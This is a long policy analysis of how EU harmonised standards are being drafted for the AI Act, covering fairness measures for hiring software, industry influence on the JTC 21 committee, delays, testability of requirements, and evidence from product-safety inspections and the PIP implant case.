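| Reoffenders the program catches | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Harmless people it flags by mistake | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

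The people the program flags are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, its developers cannot make all three percentages equal across the groups. Whoever writes one of these measures into a standard therefore decides which people the mistakes harm, and more data would not show which choice is right.

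Even the method of combining error rates matters. Gornet and Maxwell describe measures for facial recognition that average the error rates of different groups. A system that never fails in nine groups but fails 10% of the time in the tenth has the same 1% average as a system that fails 1% of the time in every group.

They conclude that standards should not prescribe a definition of fairness for a given use, set a limit on unfairness, or fix a trade-off between fairness and performance. A limit would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and firms might stop improving once they were "fair enough".

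Human oversight raises similar questions. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, legislators required at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. They set no such rule for hiring software. If a standard let recruiters approve 200 scores an hour, its drafters would in effect have decided that applicants need no real human review.

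A defender of standards can reply that all safety standards contain value judgements. The 120 mm minimum for mowers balances users' feet against cost and convenience, and the drafters of EN 18031 had to consider how much control parents should have over connected toys. But people largely agree on what counts as a mower injury, so evidence about accidents can narrow the dispute. By contrast, people can agree on every figure in the table above and still disagree about whether the program is fair.

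Another reply is that an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity and that discrimination law still applies. The presumption did not bind the Irish courts in the dispute over crushed rock, and it might not bind a court hearing a discrimination claim. These safeguards help a rejected applicant who suspects the software and can afford to sue, but many applicants will never learn how the software scored them.

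### Who sits on the committee

*Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%. About 13, or 9%, came from civil society organisations. Microsoft and IBM each had four members, and Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations.

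Large firms can also join several of the national committees that feed into JTC 21. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch.

Civil society groups find it harder to take part. Experts usually need an employer to pay their membership fees, and the work takes years. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

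In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official statistics on the committee's membership, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

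The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. Only 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified came directly from companies, so counting the consultants as independent would turn an industry majority into a minority. The group's interviewees said that some experts who backed the same point and seemed unconnected turned out to be working for the same large technology companies. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference between the counts because the questionnaire results are behind a login. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, since one person whom a company pays to attend every meeting may achieve more than several volunteers.

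The standards bodies and the European Commission have taken some steps to widen participation. In January 2023 JTC 21 set up a task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation, which publishes a newsletter on the committee's work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, though these grants cover standards of all kinds. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of standard-setting.

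The Commission has also supervised these standards more closely than usual. Seven of its officials are registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. This partly answers the objection that the Commission approves texts it lacks the staff to check.

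The European Commission defended industry's role by arguing that the work needs people who build AI systems, and that firms are the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude AI providers altogether. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but not a reason to reject the more modest demand that experts disclose who employs them, which would exclude nobody.

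The Commission also resisted publishing minutes and working documents. It said the 2024 ruling on public access covers only cited standards, because drafts have no legal effect. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has made many choices.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparent procedures at the standards bodies. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether legislators should have relied on private committees.

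### Acceptable to whom?

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that the risk remaining after a provider applies its safeguards be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who must find it acceptable. For hiring software and most other Annex III uses, the provider alone makes that judgement before sale.

Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, describe this arrangement as "meta-regulation". The law sets broad objectives and requires firms to build internal systems for meeting them, while public authorities mostly step in when they suspect a problem. With medicines, by contrast, a public authority must approve the product before it is sold. Yeung was a member of the expert group that advised the Commission on AI ethics, and Smuha coordinated it. They argue that the Commission largely overlooked the group's recommendations on fundamental rights.

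Some critics worry that assessors will check a firm's paperwork instead of its effects on people. They cite a study of oil palm plantations in Indonesia, where auditors treated company documents as the best evidence. Villagers who disagreed could point to local signs but had no documents, and the auditors regarded this as a lack of evidence. Rejected job applicants would be in a similar position if the only records belonged to the software firm and the employer.

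This creates a difficulty for Gornet and Maxwell's proposal. If standards set no limits on unfairness, the provider, rather than a private committee, decides what is acceptable unless a regulator or court intervenes.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, tries to make the provider's judgement less arbitrary with three tests drawn from the Act's wording:

| Test | What the provider should ask | Example for hiring software |
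|---|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | How are people likely to misuse the system, given normal human behaviour? | Busy recruiters reject everyone with a low score without reading the applications |
| Appropriate measures | Do the safeguards work, and are they proportionate to the risk? | The software hides the score until the recruiter has read the application |
| State of the art | Do competent firms already use something better? | Rivals routinely test for bias against people with career breaks |

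Under the third test, a bias that nobody knows how to remove might be acceptable now and unacceptable in three years.

Teichmann combines these tests with a principle from safety engineering, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A firm must keep reducing a risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a €500,000 redesign would save 50 qualified women a year from wrongful rejection. Over five years, that comes to €2,000 per woman. The firm can skip the redesign only if €2,000 is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of preventing one wrongful rejection, so somebody has to decide how much that benefit is worth.

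The Act uses "as far as possible" for certain risks in systems that keep learning, and Teichmann treats the phrase as a synonym for this principle. That is doubtful, because under the 2012 European annex to ISO 14971, the same phrase in medical-device law left no room for cost. Article 9 requires providers to design out risks as far as "technically feasible", which also does not mention cost. On a strict reading, the firm would have to pay for the redesign whatever it cost. Recital 64 supports Teichmann's more lenient reading, because it calls for measures to be proportionate as well as effective.

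The tests are least helpful when nobody knows how to remove a serious risk. Teichmann writes that a provider should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. But in an example about software that balances an electricity grid, the provider can argue that the remaining risk of blackouts is acceptable because nobody has solved the problem. The two statements are compatible only if a separate limit determines which unsolved risks are too serious, and Article 9 contains no such limit.

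Defenders of the Act can reply that somebody always has to make this judgement, and that device manufacturers have done so for years. Teichmann adds that the provider must be able to justify its decision, and that a bias causing systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable in any case. But makers of hiring software, unlike makers of riskier medical devices, don't have to convince a notified body before sale.

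### Products that change after the assessment

Product law works best for a finished object with a known purpose, such as a lift that runs in the same shaft for decades. AI systems often run on models that another company updates, and customers connect the systems to other software and find new uses for them. Smuha and Yeung criticise the Commission for treating AI like toys or measuring instruments, although AI's effects depend on the organisation and people around it.

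Combining systems can cause harm that no single assessment would reveal. Suppose a standard required a screening program to pass women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. An employer uses one program to sort applications and another to mark an online test. Each passes 80% of men and 70% of women, a ratio of 87.5%, so each meets the standard. If the second program has the same pass rates among applicants who passed the first, 64% of men and 49% of women get through both. The combined ratio is 77%, which is below the limit.

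The Act partly meets this objection. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes "interaction with other systems", and providers must monitor their products after sale. Under Article 25, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. A shop that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for compliance.

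These rules still depend heavily on what the provider intended and could foresee. The provider of the first screening program may not know that the second exists. The provider can warn employers about combining tools, but recital 65 does not require it to retrain its system for every possible misuse.

Article 27 deals with use more directly by requiring some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it. They must identify the people likely to be affected, the risks to them and the planned safeguards. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and firms that provide public services, so it does not cover most private employers. Better standards would not extend it to them, because the law sets out who must carry out the assessment.

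### What critics would do instead

The complaints about secrecy and unequal resources are arguments for reforming the standards bodies. According to the European Commission's summary of the complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory wants minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations made public. It also wants consultants to name their clients, and a better balance of interests on the committees. These changes would make it easier to see who argued for a weak requirement, but even a perfectly balanced committee would have no democratic mandate to decide how much discrimination the law permits.

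Gornet and Maxwell would keep standards but limit what they cover. Drafters could specify how to run a risk assessment, define the available measures of fairness and require firms to publish their results in a common format. Regulators and judges would then decide whether those results were acceptable in a particular case. This would draw on engineers' expertise and prevent firms from reporting only the measure most favourable to their product.

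A standard that lists fairness measures without setting limits would be harder to fit into the existing system. The Commission's checklist for reviewing drafts calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that can verify compliance objectively, and such a standard might fail that review. If the Commission did cite it, the presumption of conformity should cover only the duty to measure and report, and firms would get much less of the legal certainty they want from standards.

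Guidance from public authorities could fill part of the gap, although it does not bind the courts or create a presumption of conformity. Smuha and Yeung point to EU data protection law, under which regulators usually publish draft guidance, invite comments from the public and then issue a final version that anyone can read. The Commission can already issue guidelines under the AI Act, and said in February that it might use guidance to make up for late standards.

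The Commission could also write the rules itself. Article 41 allows it to adopt common specifications where standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, and systems that follow these specifications would get a presumption of conformity. A public institution would then be openly responsible for the choice. In February the Commission had no plans to do this for AI, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

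A stricter option is to require approval by a public authority before sale, as with medicines. This would take the decision about acceptable risk away from the provider, but it would be slow and expensive, and authorities would need enough staff to examine every hiring program and credit-scoring system on the market. The requirement could cover only the uses that most threaten people's rights, such as policing and border control.

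Legislators could also write the answers to some of the political questions into the law, as they did when they required two people to verify a biometric match. Elected politicians would then be answerable for those choices, but changing them would require new legislation.

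## Can standards for AI be written well enough and soon enough?

A committee of engineers may not finish standards for AI in time, and the standards may not contain anything an inspector can check. Even people who are happy to let the committee decide how to test AI systems can have these doubts. The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023. Three and a half years later it has cited one, EN 18286 on quality management, which covers one of the ten subjects in its request.

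### How the standards fell behind the law

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission to expect "significant delays". In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request for standards, partly to match the final text of the AI Act and partly because such "technically complex and novel" work needed a new deadline. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, and the standards bodies missed it on all ten subjects.

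They then tried to catch up. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards stopped registering AI projects unrelated to the request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The joint committee, JTC 21, had much other work. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published documents and 35 in development. One of the published documents is a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which is not among the Commission's ten subjects.

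In October 2025 the CEN and CENELEC boards agreed on exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Any draft approved in the public enquiry vote could skip the later formal vote. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

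Even the last steps are slow. EN 18286 took 265 days to go from the end of its public enquiry to its citation. The enquiry ended on 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith, and the formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October.

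The other standards are further behind. The draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was due in August 2025 but reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Work on the risk management standard began in April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, and the German enquiry on the draft closed only on 11 November 2026. If that standard also needs 265 days after its enquiry closes, the Commission will cite it in early August 2027. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it, as it did with its request for medical device standards.

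Hiring software and the other uses in Annex III originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amendment by the European Parliament and Council took effect, postponing it by 16 months to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products got an extra year, until 2 August 2028. In recital 40, the legislators blamed late standards, common specifications and guidance, as well as member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. The EU had already postponed the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment to wait for standards.

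The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. On the estimate above, makers of hiring software would have about four months to apply the risk management standard before the law applies to them.

The postponement also leaves more systems outside the rules. Under Article 111(2), as recital 39 explains it, a firm that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A firm that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version for years. The exemption matters less for software that changes often, because a significant change makes the whole Act apply to that product.

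### Late for the law, but not slow for a standard

The AI standards have taken longer than some recent ones in other fields:

| Field | Commission's request | Citation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices: risk management (ISO 14971 with its European annexes) | Took effect May 2021 | May 2022, for in vitro diagnostics | 12 months |
| Radio equipment: cybersecurity (EN 18031) | August 2022 | January 2025, with restrictions | 29 months |
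| AI: quality management (EN 18286) | May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 months |

Medical devices had an advantage in this comparison, because the text of ISO 14971 already existed and CEN only had to add the annexes linking it to the new law. Machinery had a similar advantage. The Commission accepted 16 machinery standards in a single decision in 2025, but their committees had decades of earlier editions to work from. The EU has more than 3,600 harmonised standards, according to a Commission proposal published by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's EU committee. Most fields can revise existing standards, while JTC 21 had to write the quality management standard for a law that was still changing.

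EN 18031 is a fairer comparison because it was also the first of its kind. It took a year less, but the Commission then found serious gaps in it. The Cyber Resilience Act, another new digital law, is no further ahead, with one standard published out of around 41 requested.

The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). JTC 21 has worked quickly by that measure. The mistake was arguably the Act's timetable, which left two years between entry into force and the first high-risk deadline. The Commission counts slow standard-setting in general among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market, as KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* notes.

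### How far AI moves in the meantime

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR estimated how quickly models are becoming able to do longer tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

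The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, 15.7 months after signing its revised request. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI models can handle would double about 4.4 times in that period, for example from one hour to about 20 hours.

This does not mean that AI became 20 times more dangerous or the standard 20 times more outdated. A program that ranks job applicants harms people mainly by rejecting the wrong ones, which depends on its training data and on how employers use the scores. A program from 2025 does not become more biased because other models can now write longer programs. METR's measure is also based on tasks that a model completes half the time. Safety standards have to address much rarer failures, since a camera that missed a worker half the time would be useless.

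The trend matters more for some requirements than for others. If a model can work unaided on software for a day, an attacker can use it to spend a day looking for weaknesses in someone else's system, so a list of known attacks in a cybersecurity standard could become outdated. A hiring firm might also replace its ranking program with an AI agent that searches for applicants online and interviews them. The firm's procedures for approving data and reporting incidents would still be useful, but tests designed for a program that only reads application forms would miss much of what the agent does.

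### What makes a requirement testable

The 120 mm rule for lawnmowers has everything an inspector needs. It names something to measure and sets a limit. Two laboratories with a ruler will get the same answer, and the distance has an obvious connection to injured feet. Few requirements for AI have all four of these features:

| Requirement | What to measure | Limit | Would two laboratories agree? | Connection to harm |
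|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a mower's blade | Millimetres | 120 mm | Yes | Direct |
| Records kept by a facial-recognition system | Whether each required entry is there | All of them | Yes | Indirect: records help people trace a wrongful match |
| Bias in hiring software | Women's pass rate compared with men's | None agreed | Only with large samples and a fixed method | Partial: similar pass rates do not prove that the best applicants passed |
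| Human oversight of hiring software | Share of deliberately planted errors that recruiters notice | None agreed | Only with similar recruiters and workloads | Direct: applicants suffer from the errors recruiters miss |

The bias test would be hard to specify even if the limit were settled. Under the hypothetical rule, a program must pass women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Suppose a laboratory feeds it 200 applications from each group, and it passes 100 men and 84 women. The ratio is 84%, so the program meets the rule. But with samples this small, the 95% margin of error runs from about 68% to 104%, and a second laboratory using different applications could easily find that the program fails. With 5,000 applications from each group and the same pass rates, the margin would run from 80.5% to 88%. A usable standard would have to fix the sample size or specify whether the whole margin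 must be above 80%.

Many AI systems also give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai argue that standards should count a test as reproducible if the measured property stays stable when conditions change in controlled ways, even if the outputs differ. A laboratory would first get a baseline by fixing the software version and the seeds, which are the starting numbers for a program's random choices. It would then vary the hardware, the wording of the inputs or the amount of noise in them, and report how much the result changed. Providers could supply a packaged test environment so that outsiders could run the same test. For the hiring program, the laboratory might reword the 10,000 applications several times and check that the ratio stayed above 80%.

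This is a sensible answer to the problem of random outputs, but it does not supply the limit, and Bisconti and Galisai do not think a general AI standard should. They propose that general standards describe families of tests and leave the numerical limits to separate "profiles" for fields such as medicine or rail. Where nobody knows the right limit, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. Their paper is a proposal, and it reports no trial in which several laboratories assessed the same AI system against a draft standard. Such a trial would be much better evidence that the method works.

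The connection to harm can be the hardest part to establish, because it requires knowing what the right answer was. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require calibration curves. For a hiring program, these would show whether about 70 of every 100 applicants given a 70% chance of doing well in a job actually do. But an employer sees only how the people it hired perform, and never learns whether the rejected applicants would have done better. By contrast, hospitals can follow up patients to see whether a program missed a tumour, and engineers can measure how close a person gets to a robot arm before it stops.

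Good tests will therefore probably come first for AI in physical products, where sector experts already have ways of checking the result. But the Act sets its deadlines in the opposite order, and hiring software must comply eight months before AI in regulated products.

### What the drafts contain

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the most important draft, because the Act's other requirements are ways to control risks the provider has already identified. It follows much the same steps as ISO 14971 does for medical devices but also covers risks to fundamental rights. An annex discusses how to decide when interference with those rights is acceptable.

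The draft "requires providers to establish objective criteria" for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they decide whether a system is suitable for the market. This is somewhat circular, because the Commission treats harmonised standards as leading evidence of the state of the art, while the draft refers providers to the state of the art to determine what is good enough.

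Supporters can fairly answer that ISO 14971 also lets device manufacturers set their own criteria, and that a firm can't easily move its limits after testing if it wrote them down beforehand. An inspector can compare the results with those limits. But device manufacturers can take many of the figures from standards for their particular type of device, and makers of hiring software have nothing comparable so far.

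Other drafts look easier to check. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, transparency and human oversight, sets out what a facial-recognition system must record, including when people used it, which database it searched and who reviewed the match. The cybersecurity draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard adequately addresses a given vulnerability. If it does, it would give firms more certainty than the risk-management draft.

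The drafts also depend on one another. The risk management draft includes the draft on logging and oversight in its own requirements, so a delay to one can hold up the other. The Commission warned against this in its request, under which a standard that needs another standard to work must clearly say so and cannot claim to cover the legal requirements that the other one covers.

### Writing standards about procedures

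The quickest solution is to standardise what firms do and leave the performance of their systems for later. The first AI standard to arrive was about quality management, probably because drafters could borrow from long experience in other industries. Procedural rules also go out of date slowly. For example, a rule that someone independent of the developers must try to break each new version will make sense for the next model as well as this one.

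Standards for a firm's procedures settle fewer questions about the product itself, because a firm with faultless procedures can still sell a biased program. They make sense as a first layer, but legislators who wanted them to define an "appropriate" level of accuracy will have to wait for the profiles.

If the Commission requested joint standards for the AI Act and other product laws in early 2027 and the work took four years, the standards would be ready in 2031, more than two years after the rules for AI in products take effect.

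### Skipping a vote

The October 2025 measures save less time than they might seem to. For EN 18286, 140 days passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote, and the drafters needed some of that time to deal with comments. Skipping that entire stage would have shortened a 41-month process by less than five months.

Skipping the formal vote could also make the standards worse, because JTC 21 then deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next edition. If a trade union or a research group spots a mistake during the enquiry, it could stay in the published standard for years. The Commission can still refuse to cite the standard, or restrict the citation as it did over passwords in EN 18031, but firms then lose the certainty that the shortcut was meant to give them sooner.

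CEN-CENELEC replies that the working groups see each draft before the enquiry, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that JTC 21 starts work on the next edition as soon as a standard is published. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly that edition appears.

### Rules written by the Commission

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards bodies have missed their deadline, which they have, and if it has no reason to expect a suitable standard to be cited "within a reasonable period". The Commission would have trouble showing the second condition today, because several drafts are due in 2027. Its case will be much stronger if the drafts on data or accuracy slip again.

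With common specifications, the Commission would not have to wait for consensus, but it would still need a workable test for bias and would probably have to consult many of the same experts. It must repeal a specification once it cites a standard on the same requirements, so some firms might have to adapt twice in a short time. KAN is critical of common specifications. In negotiations on other product laws, the European Parliament wanted the Commission to use them only as a last resort, and only until the new standardisation law takes effect.

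Common specifications are most useful where only a decision is missing. For example, if experts can measure how often recruiters catch planted errors but cannot agree on how often is enough, the Commission could choose a figure and take responsibility for it. A common specification would be no better than a standard where nobody knows how to measure something.

### Reforming the system

According to The Brussels Times, the Commission's proposal of October 2026 would shorten the average process to four years, allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies, and let other organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The last two changes could suit AI well, because researchers and specialist evaluators develop many of the tests and few of them have years to spend on a committee. The same changes could also give large technology companies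 another way to write the rules.

The proposal would strengthen the standards bodies' duty to involve small firms and civil society. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (3 December 2026), three small-business groups welcomed the proposal's aims but called for even stronger representation of small firms.

The Commission also wants to revise the New Legislative Framework of 2008 and the rules on market surveillance. It planned to combine these revisions with the new standardisation law in a single "European Product Act" (European Parliament, 2026). The standardisation proposal is not yet law, so it is unlikely to help much with the standards that firms need by December 2027, but it could help with the second editions of those standards.

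Even a four-year process would span 13 doublings of METR's time horizon if the present trend continued, which is uncertain. No committee can keep rewriting a standard at that speed. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require tests from "stressor libraries", collections of simulated attacks and difficult situations that experts update from time to time. The tests could then become harder without a change to the standard.

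This would fit awkwardly with how citation works. The Commission checks a particular text before giving it legal effect, and in its request it requires "clear and specific" references to any other document a standard relies on. If a private body could add tests to the library after citation, it could change what firms must do to keep the presumption of conformity without any public official approving the change. If the Commission had to approve every update, updates would take longer, though still less time than a new edition of the whole standard. The Commission could perhaps approve the procedure for choosing new tests and keep the power to reject any of them within a few weeks.

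## Do products that follow the standards turn out safer?

A standard protects people only if manufacturers follow it and if its requirements prevent injuries. EU authorities have a good deal of evidence on whether manufacturers comply, but very little on how many injuries compliance prevents.

### The Commission's 2022 evaluation

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) covers 2014 to 2020 and the 23 product laws that by then followed the framework's template. Two consultancies compared the laws' texts, surveyed and interviewed firms, authorities and notified bodies, and wrote case studies. The Commission left out market surveillance, which it had already reviewed, and most of the standardisation system, which it planned to review separately.

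The Commission concluded that the framework had provided a high level of protection, but most of its evidence is opinion. For example, 174 of 207 respondents thought harmonised standards were an effective way to conform to the essential requirements. Many respondents make or certify products, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it. Their answers are also about conformity, and products that conform do not necessarily cause fewer injuries.

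The consultants took their evidence on safety from Safety Gate, the system through which national authorities warn one another about dangerous non-food products. Authorities sent 30,532 alerts between 2005 and 2021, and the consultants could link 10,788 of them to the laws under review or their predecessors. The yearly total rose from 713 in 2005 to 2,268 in 2014 and then stayed fairly level. More active authorities send more alerts, so this rise doesn't mean that products became three times as dangerous. Hungary sent 1,392 of the linked alerts and France 875, although France has about seven times as many people.

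The main text of the evaluation describes the framework's safety performance as "demonstrated" by these data. An annex states, more convincingly, that online trade and differences between national authorities "significantly restrict" any attempt to link trends in the alerts to the framework.

The figures on cost are firmer, though they mostly concern individual laws. Complying with the law on electromagnetic compatibility costs manufacturers between 5% and 15% of their total production costs. Toy makers spent between 1% and 3% of their turnover on adapting to new safety rules, and took almost three years on average to recover the money. The European Commission concluded that the framework's benefits strongly outweigh its costs, but its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) says that nobody could quantify the benefits. Without an estimate of the injuries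 avoided, that conclusion is a matter of judgement.

The weaknesses that matter most for AI concern products that change after sale. The European Commission found that the framework's standard conformity assessment procedures do not cover later modifications. Only 15% to 20% of respondents, depending on the trend, thought the framework could accommodate digital technology "to a great extent".

The framework also has no definition of "substantial modification", the point at which a changed product counts as new and needs another assessment. Under the Blue Guide, which is not binding, a software update can count as one if it increases the risk and changes what the product does in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment. The AI Act has since filled part of this gap by defining the term and requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

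### What inspectors find when they test products

National authorities regularly buy and test one type of product together. Joint Action 2015's *Final Technical Report, Power Tools 2, Handheld electrical circular saws* (2018) describes how ten authorities tested 100 saws. *JAHARP2020 Triplet* (2023), from PROSAFE (the Product Safety Forum of Europe), covers several kinds of appliance and electronic device. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) covers toys such as model cars and walkie-talkies. PROSAFE coordinated the campaigns on saws and appliances.

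| Products | Number checked | Number that failed | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular saws | 100 | About half | Most often missing instructions or warnings; some had deficient guards, and a couple could electrocute the user |
| USB chargers | 120 | 90 | Mostly low or medium risks, with serious or high risks in a few samples |
| Tumble dryers | 30 | 19 | Mostly low or medium risks, with serious or high risks in a few samples |
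| Portable connected devices, tested for the radio energy the body absorbs | 30 | 0 | None |
| Internet-connected devices, paperwork only | 200 | 98 | Administrative faults; no laboratory tests |
| Radio-controlled toys | 88 | 71 | 53 failed interference tests; the other 18 failed only on markings, warnings or instructions |

Some other results were worse. In an earlier campaign on electric heaters, PROSAFE (2022) reported that 57 of 60 failed.

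A failure rate alone is a poor measure of danger. A saw with no warning label and a saw with a broken casing around live parts each count as one failure, but only the broken casing can electrocute someone. The toys that failed the interference tests were mainly a danger to other people, because stray signals can disrupt communications used for navigation and safety. By June 2026 the authorities had banned sales of 22 of the toys and asked for changes to seven.

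Paperwork faults still matter. If a charger's label doesn't name the manufacturer, an inspector who finds that the charger overheats may be unable to trace the rest of the batch.

### Why these samples overstate the failure rate

Inspectors in these campaigns look for products that are likely to fail. For the saws, they used checklists to pick models that already showed signs of non-compliance. PROSAFE warns that its results do not give "a statistically valid picture" of the whole market.

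Suppose shops sell 1,000 models of charger, of which 50 (5%) are dangerous. Inspectors test 100 that look suspicious because they are very cheap or have no address on the label. If 40 of the dangerous models are in that group, the inspectors report a failure rate of 40%, eight times the true rate. Choosing suspicious models helps them find dangerous chargers but exaggerates how common those chargers are. The rate also counts each model once, so a charger that sold 50 units has the same weight as one that sold a million.

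Even a random sample would not show whether standards prevent injuries. The laboratories tested the saws against harmonised standards, so a saw that failed did not follow them. The campaigns are good evidence that manufacturers and importers often put the CE mark on products that should not carry it. They are not evidence that the standards are too weak, although the restrictions on EN 18031 show that a standard can be.

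More inspections would help, but inspectors check only a tiny share of products. The European Forum for Manufacturing's *Promoting Competitiveness by Reinforcing EU Market Surveillance System* (2025) quotes a speaker who put the share for imports at 82 items in a million.

### Injuries before and after a standard

The best evidence would be that injuries from a product fell after the Commission cited a standard for it, relative to injuries from a similar product whose standard had not changed. The Commission's evaluation contains no such comparison, and no published study appears to isolate a standard's effect on injuries.

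Data on circular saws show why it is difficult to tell whether standards make products safer. Joint Action 2015 reports that a sample of French hospital emergency departments treated 166 people injured by these saws in 2012, 165 in 2013 and 150 in 2014. A quarter of the patients over the three years had to stay in hospital. Counts of this size often differ by 15 or 20 between years by chance alone, so the fall to 150 may not mean that saws became safer. The figures also do not show how old each saw was, whether it met the standard or how many hours people spent sawing. Because people keep saws for years, a better guard on new models would reduce injuries only gradually.

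There is still good reason to think some requirements work, whatever the statistics show, because their effect is easy to understand. A guard that covers a blade, for example, keeps fingers away from it. But this reasoning does not show that the whole system of standards, declarations and certificates makes people safer than another system would.

Better data may come from machinery law. In October 2024 the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) published a common template for member states' machinery data covering several calendar years. To show the effect of a standard, the data would have to link each injury to the machine's age and the edition of the standard its maker followed.

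### The PIP breast implants

A manufacturer can also hold valid certificates while it cheats. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) put the CE mark on its silicone breast implants, and its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, audited its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with cheaper industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP had concealed this from its auditors.

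The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) describes one patient's claim. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued in effect that an auditor who had inspected the implants or compared PIP's purchases with its output would have noticed that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

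The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that the Court also required a notified body to act if it has evidence that a device may not comply. But a notified body that never looked beyond the quality system was unlikely to come across such evidence.

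The judgment also left the conditions for compensation to national law. Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* points out that national courts apply different rules on fault, so the ruling may have increased uncertainty. *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (van Leeuwen, 2017) describes how hard it is to link a system of checks before sale to liability for defective products.

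In 2013, before the Court ruled, the Commission recommended unannounced audits and tightened the rules on designating notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and requires auditors to test a sample of the devices during the visit. Firms can no longer prepare for every audit, though they can still cheat between audits.

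The PIP case shows that an audit of procedures can miss a dangerous product, even when the notified body is a large, established company. Because it is a single fraud, it cannot be used to estimate how often certification fails.

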